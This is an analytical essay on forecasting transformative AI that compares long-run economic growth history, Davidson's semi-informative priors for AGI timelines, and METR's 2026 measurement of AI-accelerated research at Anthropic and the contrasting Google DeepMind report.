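Growth could also accelerate without AI if human cloning or a return to large families made higher output lead to more people again, as it did before birth rates fell. Karnofsky's list of technologies that could restart the acceleration includes "digital people", meaning computer simulations of human minds, as well as AI that automates research. Past accelerations came from farming and industry, and computers contributed little to the peak in world growth of about 5% a year in the 1960s. AI is still the most plausible cause of a sudden acceleration this century, because cloned children would take twenty years to grow up and nobody can yet simulate a human brain.

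The delay is the hardest part to estimate. James Watt's steam engine dates from the 1770s, but world output didn't sustain growth above 3% a year until after the Second World War. Software spreads much faster than steam engines, but weak links in production could still hold growth back for decades. Growth might even come first. Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes that in most growth models, growth starts to rise before AI can do everything, provided automation proceeds faster than it has in the past.

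A failed growth forecast is therefore weak evidence against AI, which could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative even if growth stayed at 3%.

### Karnofsky's argument about the burden of proof

Karnofsky uses history more modestly, to answer people who say that transformative AI this century would break a long pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it must meet a very high burden of proof. He replies that growth rates have changed enormously before, though he thinks his case would be a bit weaker if it had to rely on jumps rather than a smooth acceleration.

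The burden of proof matters because it determines how much a given piece of evidence can change someone's mind. Suppose recent progress in AI is ten times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. Someone who began with a 1 in 1,000 probability of transformative AI this century should raise it to about 1%, while someone who began with 1 in 10 should raise it to about 53%.

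History supports a starting probability well above 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't determine the number. There have been two great transitions, to farming and to industry, in about 120 centuries, which suggests roughly a 1 in 60 chance of another per century. If we count by doublings of output instead, the two transitions occurred within about fifteen doublings. A century of 3% growth contains more than four doublings, so the chance would be about one in two. The same two events produce both estimates, so Karnofsky's argument can rebut an unreasonable objection but can't supply a forecast.

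Even constant growth would make the next century strange. Morris's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about thirty times larger in a hundred years. Morris replied that hunter-gatherers could never have produced thirty times as much without settling in villages, farming, and living under chiefs.

### A starting probability from past research

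Forecasters can instead ignore growth and ask how often research programmes reach their goals. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learns each year only how much research people have done and that they haven't yet built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

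The method treats each year of research as a trial that could have succeeded. Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, then 1 in 67 in the year after if that fails too, and so on. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

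This is too high because Laplace's rule assumes an even chance of success in the very first year. Nobody should have thought in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not within twelve months. Davidson replaces that even chance with 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is then 1 in 364, and the chance of success within sixteen years is

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 16/379 = 4%

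Davidson chose 1 in 300 mostly by judgement. He looked at technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and at inventions that changed work and society, and asked how likely success would have seemed in the first year. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which give results of about 1% and 9%.

He also defined a trial in other ways. His central estimate rises to 8% if each trial is a given percentage increase in total research, and to 15% if the increase is in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Research and computing power were both growing fast, so he expected many more trials by 2036. Combining the approaches, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

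Decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence against its arriving soon. If the estimated yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364. Anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely must therefore have a reason other than those failures.

The years since 2021 also show the method's main limitation, which is that it ignores progress short of AGI. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the simple calculation for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%, even though almost everything else people have learned about AI in those years suggests the probability should rise. The method counts a system that proves new theorems but isn't AGI as a failure, just like one that can barely write a sentence. Davidson knew this and presented the result as a starting point for people to update.

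Some forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes advice that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, gave the American government in March 2025. The company expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The article explains why its author was sceptical, but a serious developer now thought advanced AI would probably arrive within two years, whereas Davidson had said perhaps by 2036.

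### Progress that GWP has not registered

By late 2026 AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. One of these problems was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of what quantum computers can do better than ordinary ones. The system's developers, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, say that it had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

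World output, meanwhile, was growing at a little over 3% a year, about as fast as before. Advances in AI can take time to raise output. A proof adds almost nothing until someone uses the result to make something, and faster research inside an AI company has little effect until other businesses adopt the models.

A new industry can also grow very fast for several years before it noticeably affects world growth. Suppose one makes up 0.1% of world output and triples every year without displacing anything else. It adds 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. World growth often varies by half a point, so economists would probably not notice the industry's effect until the third year.

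AI companies' revenue offers an earlier signal. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing at a pace of eightfold a year. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. The combined rate can rise this way even if neither company speeds up, as it did for the saver with two accounts in Hanson's model. Todd asks whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

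Slow GWP growth is consistent with a transition that is well under way, but also with AI that never contributes much to the economy. Clark, for example, thinks the world is in the early stages of a singularity, which he defines as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. That kind of singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite, and it could happen without any change in GWP growth.

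### Measuring the speed of AI research

Researchers can also measure whether AI is speeding up its own development, without using economic data. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

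Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

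Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But tasks with clear answers are easier to measure than most real work, and AI may be improving faster on them.

Earlier public statements were also misleadingly cautious. In August Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating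 AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold counts expected as well as observed progress. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

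### What a doubled pace would imply

Cotra explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't changed, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour.

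Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation depends on how easily extra work can make up for limited experiments.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In this argument, as in the one behind the growth equation, progress speeds up further progress, and it should be tested the same way. The extrapolation starts from a single doubling of the pace, whereas Roodman had about fifteen doublings of output. But researchers can observe the feedback directly and measure it again in a few months.

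The shape of the curve is also in dispute, as it is for economic history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the trend. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so direct knowledge of the field doesn't guarantee a good forecast either.

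### A different answer from Google DeepMind

A month earlier, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reached a different conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much it speeds up research.

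In late November the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to say something different. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that he credited Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. The two statements may be compatible. Research gets harder over time, so a laboratory needs more and more effort to keep its usual pace, and AI could supply that effort without pushing progress above the trend. Alternatively, the situation may have changed within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have described the company's prospects more favorably than a safety report would. An interview isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, and no outside group has published a study of Google DeepMind as detailed as METR's of Anthropic.

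Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### What each kind of evidence offers a forecaster

| Evidence | Range of outcomes | Timing of AI | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run population and output | Much faster growth, stagnation or collapse | No usable date | Faster GWP growth, probably late |
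| Past research efforts | AGI may take decades or may never come | 1–18% by 2036, before other evidence | None beyond the amount of research |
| Measurements of AI research | Little about the wider economy | Informative about the next year or two | Faster progress inside laboratories |

Despite the redactions, the direct measurements deserve far more weight than the growth curves in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, because they measure AI itself and new data can contradict them within months. A forecaster who uses the measurements also doesn't have to guess how long growth will take to respond to AI.

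METR's figures are much less useful for judging what would happen next. Even if AI fully automated AI research, we couldn't use them to predict how quickly hospitals, builders or governments would change. Economic history at least includes two cases in which the whole economy's growth rate changed, and many in which societies declined.

Evidence about AI progress and evidence about economic growth can also conflict. Suppose METR returned to Anthropic in late 2027 and found that progress had slowed to its earlier rate, while spending on data centres had raised world growth by half a percentage point. Forecasters should then expect advanced AI later than they did before, even though GWP was growing faster.
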